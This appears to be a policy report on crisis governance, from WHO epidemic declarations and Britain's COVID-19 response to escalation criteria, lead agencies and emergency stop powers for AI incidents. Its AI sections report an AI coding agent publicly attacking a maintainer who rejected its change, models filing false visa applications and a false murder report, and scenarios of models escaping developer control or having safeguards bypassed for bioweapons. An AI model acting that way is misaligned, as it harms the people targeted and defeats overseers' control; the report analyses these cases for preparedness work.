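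**Ebola in West Africa.** Guinea reported its outbreak in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control. WHO officials worried that month that declaring an emergency might anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to internal emails that the Associated Press later published. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in August, after an infected traveller had flown to Nigeria and countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. A panel commissioned by WHO called the delay unjustifiable and recommended an intermediate level of alert.

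The Emergency Committee for COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases, and split almost evenly on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. Several members thought it too early to declare one because the choice was restrictive and binary, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare a PHEIC. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, 18 other countries had a total of 83, and the virus had spread from person to person in three of those countries. Tedros declared the emergency that day.

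The week's delay in declaring COVID-19 an emergency probably mattered less than the month that followed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. But it called February 2020 a "lost month", in which most countries waited to see what would happen. Michael Bartos, lead editor at the Panel's secretariat, writes that the warning came soon enough but the response was too slow. Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam and South Korea acted early, while most other governments waited until early March, when they had evidence of widespread disease at home.

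In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, by contrast, the alarm came almost at once. Even so, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda received the same alarm, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports no new cases there between 16 July and late August. Eastern DRC had an armed conflict and probably a much larger hidden outbreak at the start. Health workers there were also paid late, which caused tension and delay, according to a joint statement by the responding agencies in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). A declaration could not fix these problems, but the early one may still have helped, since nobody knows how the epidemic would have gone with a later one.

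### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule tells a decision-maker when to act under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that acting now would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting pays if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If the avoidable loss is 50 times the cost of acting, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/50, or 2%. Someone who acts at exactly 2% will raise 49 false alarms for every real one, but will still break even, because 50 actions cost as much as the one disaster they avert.

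*L* covers only the damage that the action would prevent. An alarm prevents no damage if nobody acts on it, however severe the disease. The lost month of February 2020 therefore lowers the value of a declaration alone and raises the value of one with measures attached.

The rule also explains why a yes-or-no alarm works badly, since each measure has its own cost and therefore its own threshold. Suppose that sending laboratories a test protocol costs a thousandth of the loss it could avoid, and closing schools costs a fifth. Sending the protocol is then worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, but closing schools only at 20%. With a single alarm, officials either take the low-cost steps too late or seem to call for the expensive ones too early. In January 2020, even the members who voted no could hardly have put the chance of serious international spread below 2%. They may have been thinking of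 the travel bans that a declaration tends to prompt, which cost far more than a warning.

The simple rule leaves out a third option, waiting. It makes sense when a few days will bring decisive information and the danger grows slowly, which is rarely true in the early weeks of an outbreak.

### False alarms

The person who decides whether to raise an alarm rarely bears the costs and the losses in the same proportion as everyone else. For example, a regional governor's region might pay the whole cost of an alarm in lost tourism but suffer only a tenth of the loss that the alarm prevents. The governor's ratio of avoidable loss to cost is then 5 instead of the country's 50, and the probability needed to justify an alarm rises from 2% to 20%. A governor who reasons correctly can therefore stay silent at 15%, even though the country as a whole would want a warning. An adviser who is blamed for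 missed disasters but faces no penalty for false alarms has the opposite bias and will warn too often.

People and governments give warnings earlier when they lose less by doing so. This is one practical reason for WHO's advice against closing borders in 2026. Compensating farmers who report sick animals has the same effect.

Frequent false alarms may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. If only half the public follows a warning and the cost stays the same, the avoidable loss halves and the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) expects false alarms about AI to damage credibility and create pressure for looser standards.

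The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, and it is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of recent warnings that were false was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether they took shelter. The first result deserves somewhat more weight, because casualty counts record what happened in real storms, while surveys record what people say they do. Neither result is much evidence about alarms that come once in several years and require people to change their lives for months.

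### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The decision rule assumes one decision-maker, but many emergencies need several parties to hold back or pay at the same time. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how people behave when they know a disaster threshold exists but are unsure where it is.

The players sat in groups of ten, and each could put up to 20 chips into a common pot. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip in the pot. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, the widest being 100 to 200. Before choosing, the players could announce what they intended to give.

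A player who contributes a €1 chip gets €0.05 back, so contributing costs €0.95. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is about to reach it, a player who withholds one chip brings on the disaster and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. Withholding the chip then pays, even though contributing it would be worth €2 to the ten players together. Withholding starts to pay when the range is about 16 chips wide, because €15 ÷ 16 is roughly €0.95.

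The players behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Although all the groups had the same resources and faced the same loss, those with a narrow range often avoided the disaster, while those with a wide range almost always failed to.

Mengesha applies the result to frontier developers, who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and cannot see how their competitors would respond. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because the players had no government that could compel them, and how people behave with small sums of money in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a company treats a risk to its own survival. The experiment still gives a reason to agree on a definite trigger, even when scientists cannot identify an exact threshold. An agreed number can restore the incentive to cooperate if each party loses something when the number is crossed. Without that consequence, everyone still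 faces the original uncertainty.

### Escalation criteria for AI incidents

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew up 27 possible considerations from AI law, incident databases and the rules of fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor asks these in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
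2. Does the law exclude the field, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
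6. Does containment need several countries?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a fault which other systems or countries may share?

There are three outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, and applies when the incident meets the third criterion or causes severe harm that crosses borders. "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer help, and covers near misses and less severe cross-border events. The health committee had no such intermediate option in January 2020. Everything else is "discard".

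Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The scheme worked best on single, plainly serious events, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It was harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small events. For example, the Grok chatbot's image tool produced, at its peak, about 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour of people who had not consented. One picture might rate level 2 or 3, and only the fourth criterion lets an assessor count the pictures together.

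In the paper, the Grok pictures and a second case, about psychological harm from chatbots, both escalated once the assessors had grouped the events and judged their severity. By the paper's own account, though, neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale's numerical descriptions. Read strictly, the criteria would not have escalated either case, so the assessors' judgement seems to have made the difference. The same team designed the scheme, chose the incidents and decided the outcomes. The exercise is good at exposing gaps but cannot establish how often the criteria would be right.

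Some harms have no start date. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that number alone triggered an alert, there would be one every week. They propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of harm. This would require common definitions and continuous data from several developers, and neither exists yet.

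Numerical thresholds also have to be set at a useful level. California's law defines a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules for digital incidents in finance use much lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. A bank can check those figures during an incident, whereas an AI developer may never learn how many people a misused model has injured.

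Official Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They add that Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security problems, and less with catastrophes.

### Developers' own thresholds

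Frontier developers set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for events that have occurred. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" ratings, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release.

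AI developers' risk levels are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic's levels are sets of safeguards that a model of a given capability requires. OpenAI's ratings describe how much a capability could contribute to severe harm, and DeepMind's levels mark the point where a model could become dangerous without extra protection. Each company also picks its own tests and interprets its own results. A minister who hears that one model is "High" and another has reached "Level 3" cannot tell which is more dangerous. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define their tiers by measurable capabilities and to include at least one tier that no current model has reached. This gives governments some notice, but each developer still defines its own tiers.

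Mengesha points out that the companies' triggers deal with one hazard at a time. They specify no clear response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, or to a cyber attack that disables the safety procedures of a biological laboratory. Competition can also change the thresholds, since Anthropic has said it may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies would file their planned responses in advance.

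Even a common scale would not be enough to determine when an emergency has begun. A model can cross a cyber capability threshold while nobody is under attack, and criminals can do serious damage with an older model that is below every threshold.

### Two ambiguous cases

One of the ten incidents shows how assessors applied the criteria of Gomez and colleagues when facts were missing. An AI coding agent offered a change to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and attacked them in public. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, and the assessors chose "alert" for the incident.

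The result depends on the third criterion. If the operator told the agent to attack, this was harassment with a new tool, and the harm to one person's reputation is far below level 4. If the agent acted on its own and nobody could stop it, an assessor could call it a loss of control and escalate at once. Nobody knew which of these had happened. "Alert" is still a sensible answer under the decision rule, because the burden of an international response would far outweigh the harm it could prevent here, while finding the operator might take a few phone calls. But the scheme does not assign anyone to make those calls or set a date for reassessing the event. WHO's temporary recommendations, by contrast, expire after three months unless it renews them, which forces a review.

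In the other case, Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and nobody had confirmed whether AI had helped. The assessors discarded the case because the first criterion is whether AI was a cause. Under the health regulations, an unknown cause counts in favour of reporting an event, but here it led the assessors to drop a possible weapons case. The police had already stopped the plot, and the accused knew some toxicology, so AI may well have been irrelevant. Still, checking would have taken little effort, and a model that helps people make poison could help others too. If the assessors asked about weapons before causes, the case would stay on "alert" until investigators found out whether the accused had used a chatbot.

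## Who leads, and with what legal powers

Most governments choose in advance a lead body to direct the response to each kind of crisis. For an outbreak, it is usually the health department. But naming a lead body is not enough, because a health minister cannot order the education ministry to close schools or make the finance ministry pay people to stay at home.

### The main choices

A lead department has the experts and the contacts with hospitals or companies, and it can start work before the prime minister has time for the problem. But it has no authority over other departments, and it reports on its own performance. The centre of government can settle disputes and commit money, but it has few specialists and many other responsibilities. Governments often start with the department and move the lead to the centre as the crisis grows, which works only if someone notices in time that the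 department can no longer cope.

A government also has to decide how much regions may do on their own. Regional leaders know their hospitals and can act before the national government does, but they may bid against each other for the same supplies.

Scientific advisers can be separate from decision-makers or be among them. Britain separates them, with SAGE advising and ministers deciding. In Northern Ireland, the chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers but also had policy responsibilities in the health department. He told the Covid inquiry that he could seem to be trying to wear two hats. Advice from someone in his position shapes policy quickly, but other ministers may suspect that it serves his department. Hallett's report on the pandemic, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), recommends making the post independent.

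### Incident command

Fire services decide who leads through incident command, a well-tested system that California's agencies developed after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different services had used different terms and followed separate plans. One commander takes charge of each incident. Section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance, and every person reports to one superior, who supervises roughly three to seven people. Everyone uses the same terms, so a crew from another state can join without learning new ones. As the incident grows, the commander appoints people to more roles, and a more senior officer who takes over is formally briefed first. If several agencies have legal responsibility, their commanders agree on one plan.

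Incident command works less well when a crisis spans the whole government. Everyone at a wildfire wants to put it out, but closing schools in an epidemic protects some people at the expense of others, and only elected leaders have the standing to make that choice. A commander also cannot take over ministers' legal powers or budgets. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre studied how American search and rescue teams used incident command, and concluded in 2006 that it works best when the people involved already form a community and the tasks are routine for them. Governments can still use it for parts of a national response that meet those conditions, such as running a vaccination centre.

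### Britain in early 2020

Britain began the pandemic with its health department in the lead. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, agreed in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his department was in charge in a health emergency, and called himself "essentially the lead responder in the first instance". He chaired the early meetings of COBR, the central crisis committee. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of them before 2 March, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the school holiday in mid-February.

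The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says a lack of testing hid how far the virus had spread. The health department made this worse by giving misleading assurances, and many people in government already believed the country was well prepared. Letting a lead department report on itself carries this risk. Until the centre of government had its own staff and data, it could do little to check what Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told it.

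SAGE could not fill the gap, because its job was to give a consensus view of the science, not to make or deliver policy. Hallett notes that it was not designed for a crisis so broad or long, and it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. The government also failed to give it clear objectives. A modeller can estimate how many people a measure would keep out of hospital, but cannot say whether that is enough until ministers decide whether to slow the epidemic or stop it. SAGE also got the epidemic's doubling time wrong, which made waiting look safer than it was.

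In mid-March the British government set up Ministerial Implementation Groups, and SAGE's established reporting line to COBR lapsed. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said it was less clear how scientific advice reached the new groups, though he and his colleagues still briefed Downing Street directly. In May, after about ten weeks that included the worst of the first wave, the government replaced the groups with a strategy committee, an operations committee and a taskforce to support them. Vallance called this a more sensible system.

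Moving the lead to the centre was not enough by itself. The Inquiry describes a "toxic and chaotic" culture there and says that ministers often bypassed the Cabinet.

### Four governments, one mistake

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, so in principle each could have acted before the UK government did. The Inquiry found that they relied too much on it to lead. Distrust between Johnson and some of their leaders later made joint decisions harder.

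Having several governments protects against a mistake by one of them only if each makes its own judgement. Suppose each of four governments has a 30% chance of acting too late. If they judge independently, the chance that all four are late is less than 1% (0.3⁴), but if three copy the fourth, it is 30%. In March 2020, the UK's four governments were close to the second case.

By the autumn the four governments had diverged, so their ways of making decisions can be roughly compared. The table draws on the Inquiry's summary.

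| Government | Who decided | What it did in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, for England | The prime minister's circle, often without the Cabinet | Weak restrictions, then a national lockdown on 5 November |
| Scotland | A small group of ministers | Strict local measures, introduced quickly; no nationwide lockdown |
| Wales | The full Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Received advice to tighten on 5 October; began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October |
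| Northern Ireland | A divided Executive with largely independent departments | Four weeks of restrictions from 16 October, against advice to have six |

England and Scotland both left decisions to a few people but got opposite results, so concentrating authority does not explain much by itself. Wales consulted its whole Cabinet and still took 18 days to act on advice.

Wales also shows that legal powers need money behind them. Its first minister, Mark Drakeford, asked the Treasury to bring forward wage support for the October firebreak, but the Treasury refused. It extended its existing wage scheme across the UK just over a week after the firebreak began, once England needed a lockdown too.

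### What a week's delay cost

By 13 March 2020 it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if ill and keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The Inquiry concludes that there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had started a week earlier.

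The figure matches the result of a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. They divided the population of each English region by age and stage of infection, with separate compartments for hospitals and care homes, and fitted the model to data on deaths, admissions and test results. They let the transmission rate change direction on dates when the government had announced or changed its measures. When they reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. The number of lives saved could therefore be from about 10,000 to 33,000, even if the model is right.

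In 2021, the statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the model so that transmission could change smoothly at any time, not just on the dates of government measures. They also corrected some of the assumed delays between infection and illness. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the original model gave no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

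This criticism weakens the figure of 23,000 more than it weakens the case for acting earlier. If infections fell before the lockdown, it was probably because people had responded to the advice of 16 March and to the news. In that case, giving the advice earlier would also have saved lives. The Inquiry says that earlier advice might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The count also stops on 1 July, so it does not account for people spared in spring who would have caught the virus in the second wave.

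If cases had kept doubling every three to four days, a week's delay would have multiplied them by roughly 3.4 to 5, according to the doubling formula given earlier. In the model, the delay only doubled deaths. The difference may be partly because the epidemic was already slowing between 16 and 23 March.

### What Britain has changed

In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2026) says it would manage the first phase of a future pandemic through COBR and then consider moving to a taskforce in the Cabinet Office. By default, it would use two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, a structure close to the one Britain improvised in May 2020. The Cabinet Secretary would appoint one official to run the taskforce. The taskforce would assemble the data itself, so ministers would no longer depend on the lead department's account of its own performance.

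The devolved governments would send liaison officers to the taskforce, and their scientific advisers could observe SAGE from the start. Their ministers still have no guaranteed seat at COBR, because the chair decides case by case whom to invite. The plan also sets no condition for moving from COBR to the taskforce. The government would "consider" it at the time, so the move could again come late.

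### The American change of lead

The United States changed who led its pandemic response twice in early 2020. The health secretary, Alex Azar, chaired the White House task force from late January. On 26 February President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. On 19 March the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally deals with hurricanes and floods, took over running the federal response from the health department. Federal plans had given FEMA a supporting role.

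FEMA was a reasonable choice because it has regional offices, experience moving supplies and staff trained in incident command. But it was used to sending goods from unaffected states to a damaged one. In March 2020 every state needed the same masks and ventilators at once, and FEMA had to learn the medical supply market while the epidemic was growing.

Trump had told governors on 16 March to try to get equipment themselves. They ended up bidding against each other, against hospitals and sometimes against FEMA. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared it to an eBay auction with 50 other states, and said the price of a ventilator had risen from $25,000 to $45,000. Massachusetts lost an order of three million masks at the port of New York, and its governor, Charlie Baker, then used the New England Patriots' team plane to fetch more than a million from China.

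When factories are already working at full capacity, higher bids don't increase the supply of ventilators in the short term. They only determine who gets them, and a rich state with few patients can outbid a poor one with many. In May, seven north-eastern states agreed to buy together. This stopped them from bidding against one another, but they still had to compete with other buyers.

### Central command or distributed authority

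The American scramble for supplies is the best evidence for central command. A single buyer has more bargaining power and can send scarce goods where they will save the most lives. A central body can also weigh harms that fall on different departments against each other, and stop a region from keeping its own cases low at its neighbours' expense.

A central body, however, is slow to learn about local conditions, and its mistakes affect everyone. American states that closed early in March 2020 did not have to wait for the federal government to recognise the danger. Regions that try different measures can also see from each other's results what works, although few governments in 2020 ran these experiments well enough to learn much.

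Christensen, Danielsen and colleagues compared crisis coordination structures in six European countries in 2016 and found mixtures of hierarchy and network. Their comparison shows that pure central command is rare in practice. Boin and colleagues similarly found that central control during COVID-19 was seldom complete and did not last. The six-country comparison examined how governments organise themselves, so it cannot establish which mixture saves more lives.

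A sensible way to divide powers is by who would suffer from a mistake. Central government should buy scarce supplies, set data standards and control borders, because each region's choices on these matters directly affect the others. Local authorities can still open hospital wards and trace contacts. Restrictions on daily life are harder to assign, because infections spread across regional borders but compliance depends on local support. Letting regions impose stricter rules than central government, with money to pay for them, would at least have allowed Wales to act sooner.

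### Emergency powers and their safeguards

A leader often needs legal powers that would be unacceptable in normal times, such as the power to order people to stay at home. A government may keep these powers too long or use them for something else. On 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree with no end date, and created prison terms of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hindered the response. The decree powers ended in June, but at the same time parliament made it easier for the government to declare a medical emergency in future.

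Time limits are the simplest safeguard because the government has to argue for a power again to keep it, rather than opponents having to find a majority to end it. But renewal can become routine. US national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since.

The effectiveness of legislative review depends on its timing. Ministers imposed England's first lockdown rules on 26 March 2020 under a procedure that lets regulations take effect before Parliament approves them. The House of Commons did not debate and approve them until 4 May, when overturning them was hardly realistic. The Inquiry recommends that Parliament should normally vote first. When that is impossible, it recommends that rules should typically expire within two months and that ministers should report on their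 use of the powers every two months. The UK Government calls expiry dates and reports useful but refuses to commit to them in advance, preferring to decide case by case. Ministers would therefore choose the safeguards on their own powers during an emergency, when they are busiest.

The US Congress can pass a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him.

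Courts don't need a legislative majority to strike down a measure, but they are slow, so their rulings matter more for the next emergency than for the current one. France's highest administrative court ordered the government in May 2020 to lift its blanket ban on religious gatherings, about two months after the ban began. Michigan's supreme court ruled that October that the governor had lacked the authority for orders she had issued since the end of April.

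The law also has to be clear to the people who apply it. The Inquiry found that British leaders confused official advice with binding rules, which damaged trust and sometimes made it practically impossible for the police to enforce the rules.

### Who would lead in an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assesses how well the US government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a developer loses control of a system that does AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals a model's weights. In the third, users bypass the safeguards on an openly released model to make biological weapons.

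Wasil and colleagues warned that a junior official might hear a worrying report and not know whom to tell. If the report did reach a senior official, that person might not understand why a model's skill at AI research is a security threat. Even if the official did understand, there might be no plan to follow. They recommended a dedicated AI emergency office, a clearer division of duties among agencies, and written plans with the contact details of developers and cloud providers. They modelled the office on the one the White House created for pandemics after COVID-19.

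The plan calls for the government to halt a system's development, secure its weights and call a meeting of experts in the first 48 hours after signs that the system is escaping control. It does not cite a law that would let the government order the halt. It is also partly out of date because it relies on reporting duties in an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

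The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found many of the same gaps 17 months later in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). The paper says that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, which lack the security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the nation. It proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, the lead agency for AI risks.

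Yet CNAS also wants the White House science office and the National Security Council to lead a joint working group, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to maintain the incident-response playbooks. Each has a reasonable claim to its part, but if an AI agent started shutting down water utilities, three or four bodies could each expect another to take charge. A testing centre can advise the FBI or the Pentagon but cannot direct them, so it would be a particularly weak leader and better suited to an advisory role like SAGE's.

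The federal playbooks need work. CNAS asks for a definition of an AI incident that separates attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger infrastructure or national security. The distinction matters for leadership because CISA could plausibly lead the response to the first two, while a health agency might lead when a medical model malfunctions. NIST, the US standards institute, says in workshop slides that it plans to start work on guidance for responding to AI misuse and malfunction.

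### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. "Super Intelligence" is the term he has told US agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

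The Force must keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans from the technology, two tasks that may conflict. Under its charter, as described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it is to address threats while preventing overregulation. Clayton points out that the United States promoted aviation and safety at the same time. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, after a fatal crash raised doubts about whether one agency could do both.

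The Force must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It is also reviewing how agencies learn about breaches and other failures. At its first meeting it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

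The Force started giving instructions well before its report was due. After it emerged that Anthropic's models had filed false visa applications and sent the police a false murder report, the Force declared that AI companies must disclose every security breach immediately and repair the damage. It called this a critical national security duty and said it would not tolerate delay. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the statement specified no penalties. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said on 17 October that the Force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. In the same interview he said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting.

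The demand for immediate disclosure is therefore closer to strong advice than to law. It may work on a company that wants government contracts and good relations with the White House, but a foreign developer or a company that expects a ruinous lawsuit has less reason to comply. British police had trouble enforcing advice that people took for law, and a federal official who wanted to act on a late report would face a similar difficulty.

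The Force has begun to act as a lead body, but Trump's announcement does not put it in charge during an incident or give it power to direct a company. Its leaders bring some powers with them, since Ferguson's commission can demand documents and sue over deceptive practices. The four leaders do not represent the agencies most likely to handle an emergency, which are CISA (Department of Homeland Security), the testing centre (Commerce Department) and the FBI (Justice Department). Clayton also has to run the intelligence agencies, and AFP notes in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) that he has no background in the technology industry. Neither need be a problem if he has good advisers and a deputy who can work on AI full time.

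### Powers to stop a model or cut off its computing

Clayton argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. But these laws mainly punish or compensate after the harm is done. In an emergency, the government needs the power to make a developer switch off a model, or a data centre cut off a customer, within hours.

| Law | What it could do in an AI emergency | Main limits |
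|---|---|---|
| US: International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Bar a foreign customer from American cloud services | Needs a declared emergency that originates largely abroad |
| US: Defense Production Act | Direct companies' production in the national interest | Its key parts had expired by November 2025; Congress wrote it mainly to make companies supply things |
| US: CISA emergency directives | Make federal civilian agencies disconnect a system within days or hours | Do not bind developers, independent agencies or national security systems |
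| US: Communications Act, section 706 | Let the president close communication facilities | Requires war or the threat of war; its use on data centres would be new |
| US: court orders | Stop a company's conduct, or let the FBI remove malicious software from private computers | Need a legal claim or a suspected crime, and a judge |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Let ministers make almost any temporary rule, including an order to a data centre | Strict tests; rules lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them; no government has ever used it |
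| EU: AI Act | Let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Built for models on the market and for a regulator's pace |
| EU: NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Let national authorities give cloud and data centre operators binding instructions to prevent or remedy a security incident | Concerns the security of the operator's own services; depends on each country's law |

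A national emergency declaration gives the US president access to more than 130 statutory powers, according to CNAS, but no federal statute plainly allows an agency to order an American developer to stop running a model because it is dangerous. Presidents have used the foreign-emergency law most, in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976, but it is poorly suited to cases where an American company's model harms Americans. The federal government can act quickly on its own systems. In 2024, CISA directed federal civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days, but the order did not bind private hospitals that used the same product.

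Britain has one very broad emergency power and nothing smaller. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, and a minister can make them alone if waiting for the usual procedure would cause serious harm. But the emergency must threaten serious damage, existing laws must be inadequate and the regulations must be proportionate. The government did not use these powers even for COVID-19, so officials would probably hesitate to use them for an AI agent that had hacked a few companies. A review of the Act is due before Parliament by March 2027. The government wants it to cover pandemics and other crises that affect the whole system, so it could also settle whether and how the Act applies to AI.

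The EU has the most direct power over models, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to restrict or withdraw one. But this power is aimed at products on the European market, so it is doubtful how far it extends to models that companies use only internally, and several of the 2026 incidents involved such models. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe also doesn't stop copies from running elsewhere, such as in Texas.

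Wasil and colleagues stress that an order to a developer can't stop copies of a model once someone has stolen or published the weights. The only remaining way to stop them is through the companies that provide the computers, so the lack of power over data centres is the more important gap to fill. Even that power wouldn't reach copies on privately owned machines.

Governments might misuse a quick stop order, or use it in good faith and cut off a model that hospitals depend on. The pandemic safeguards suggest a way to limit both risks. A named official could order a cloud provider to suspend one customer, or a developer to suspend one model, for 72 hours. The order would lapse unless a judge extended it, and the official would have to publish the reasons afterwards. Three days is long enough to stop an AI agent and find out what it was doing, but too short for a government to gain much by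 abusing the power.

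## Keeping the coordinating body working during the crisis

A crisis can disable the body that is supposed to manage it. An epidemic can infect ministers who meet in one room, and a cyber attack can take down the network officials would use to discuss it. Continuity is the ability of a coordinating body to keep working when it loses people, buildings or communications.

### Leaders who fell ill in 2020

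On 27 March 2020, four days after ordering the lockdown, Boris Johnson announced that he had COVID-19. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, tested positive the same day, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, isolated with symptoms. Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, fell ill that weekend. Johnson kept working by video until he entered hospital on 5 April. Doctors moved him to intensive care the next day, and he did not return to work until 27 April.

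Britain has no law on who takes over from a prime minister. Johnson asked Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, to deputise for him "where necessary". Raab chaired the main meetings and announced on 16 April that the lockdown would last at least three more weeks. But nobody had set out publicly what he could decide alone, and he said ministers would carry out the instructions Johnson had already given. That was adequate in April because Johnson had made the main decision, to order a lockdown, before he fell ill. If he had fallen ill in mid-March, his deputy would have had no instructions on whether to order one.

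In the United States, the 25th Amendment to the constitution lets a president transfer power to the vice president by signing a letter, and take it back the same way. Donald Trump did not transfer power when he was in hospital with COVID-19 from 2 to 5 October 2020. If a president is too ill to sign or refuses to, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can make the transfer, but cabinet members may hesitate to act against the person who appointed them.

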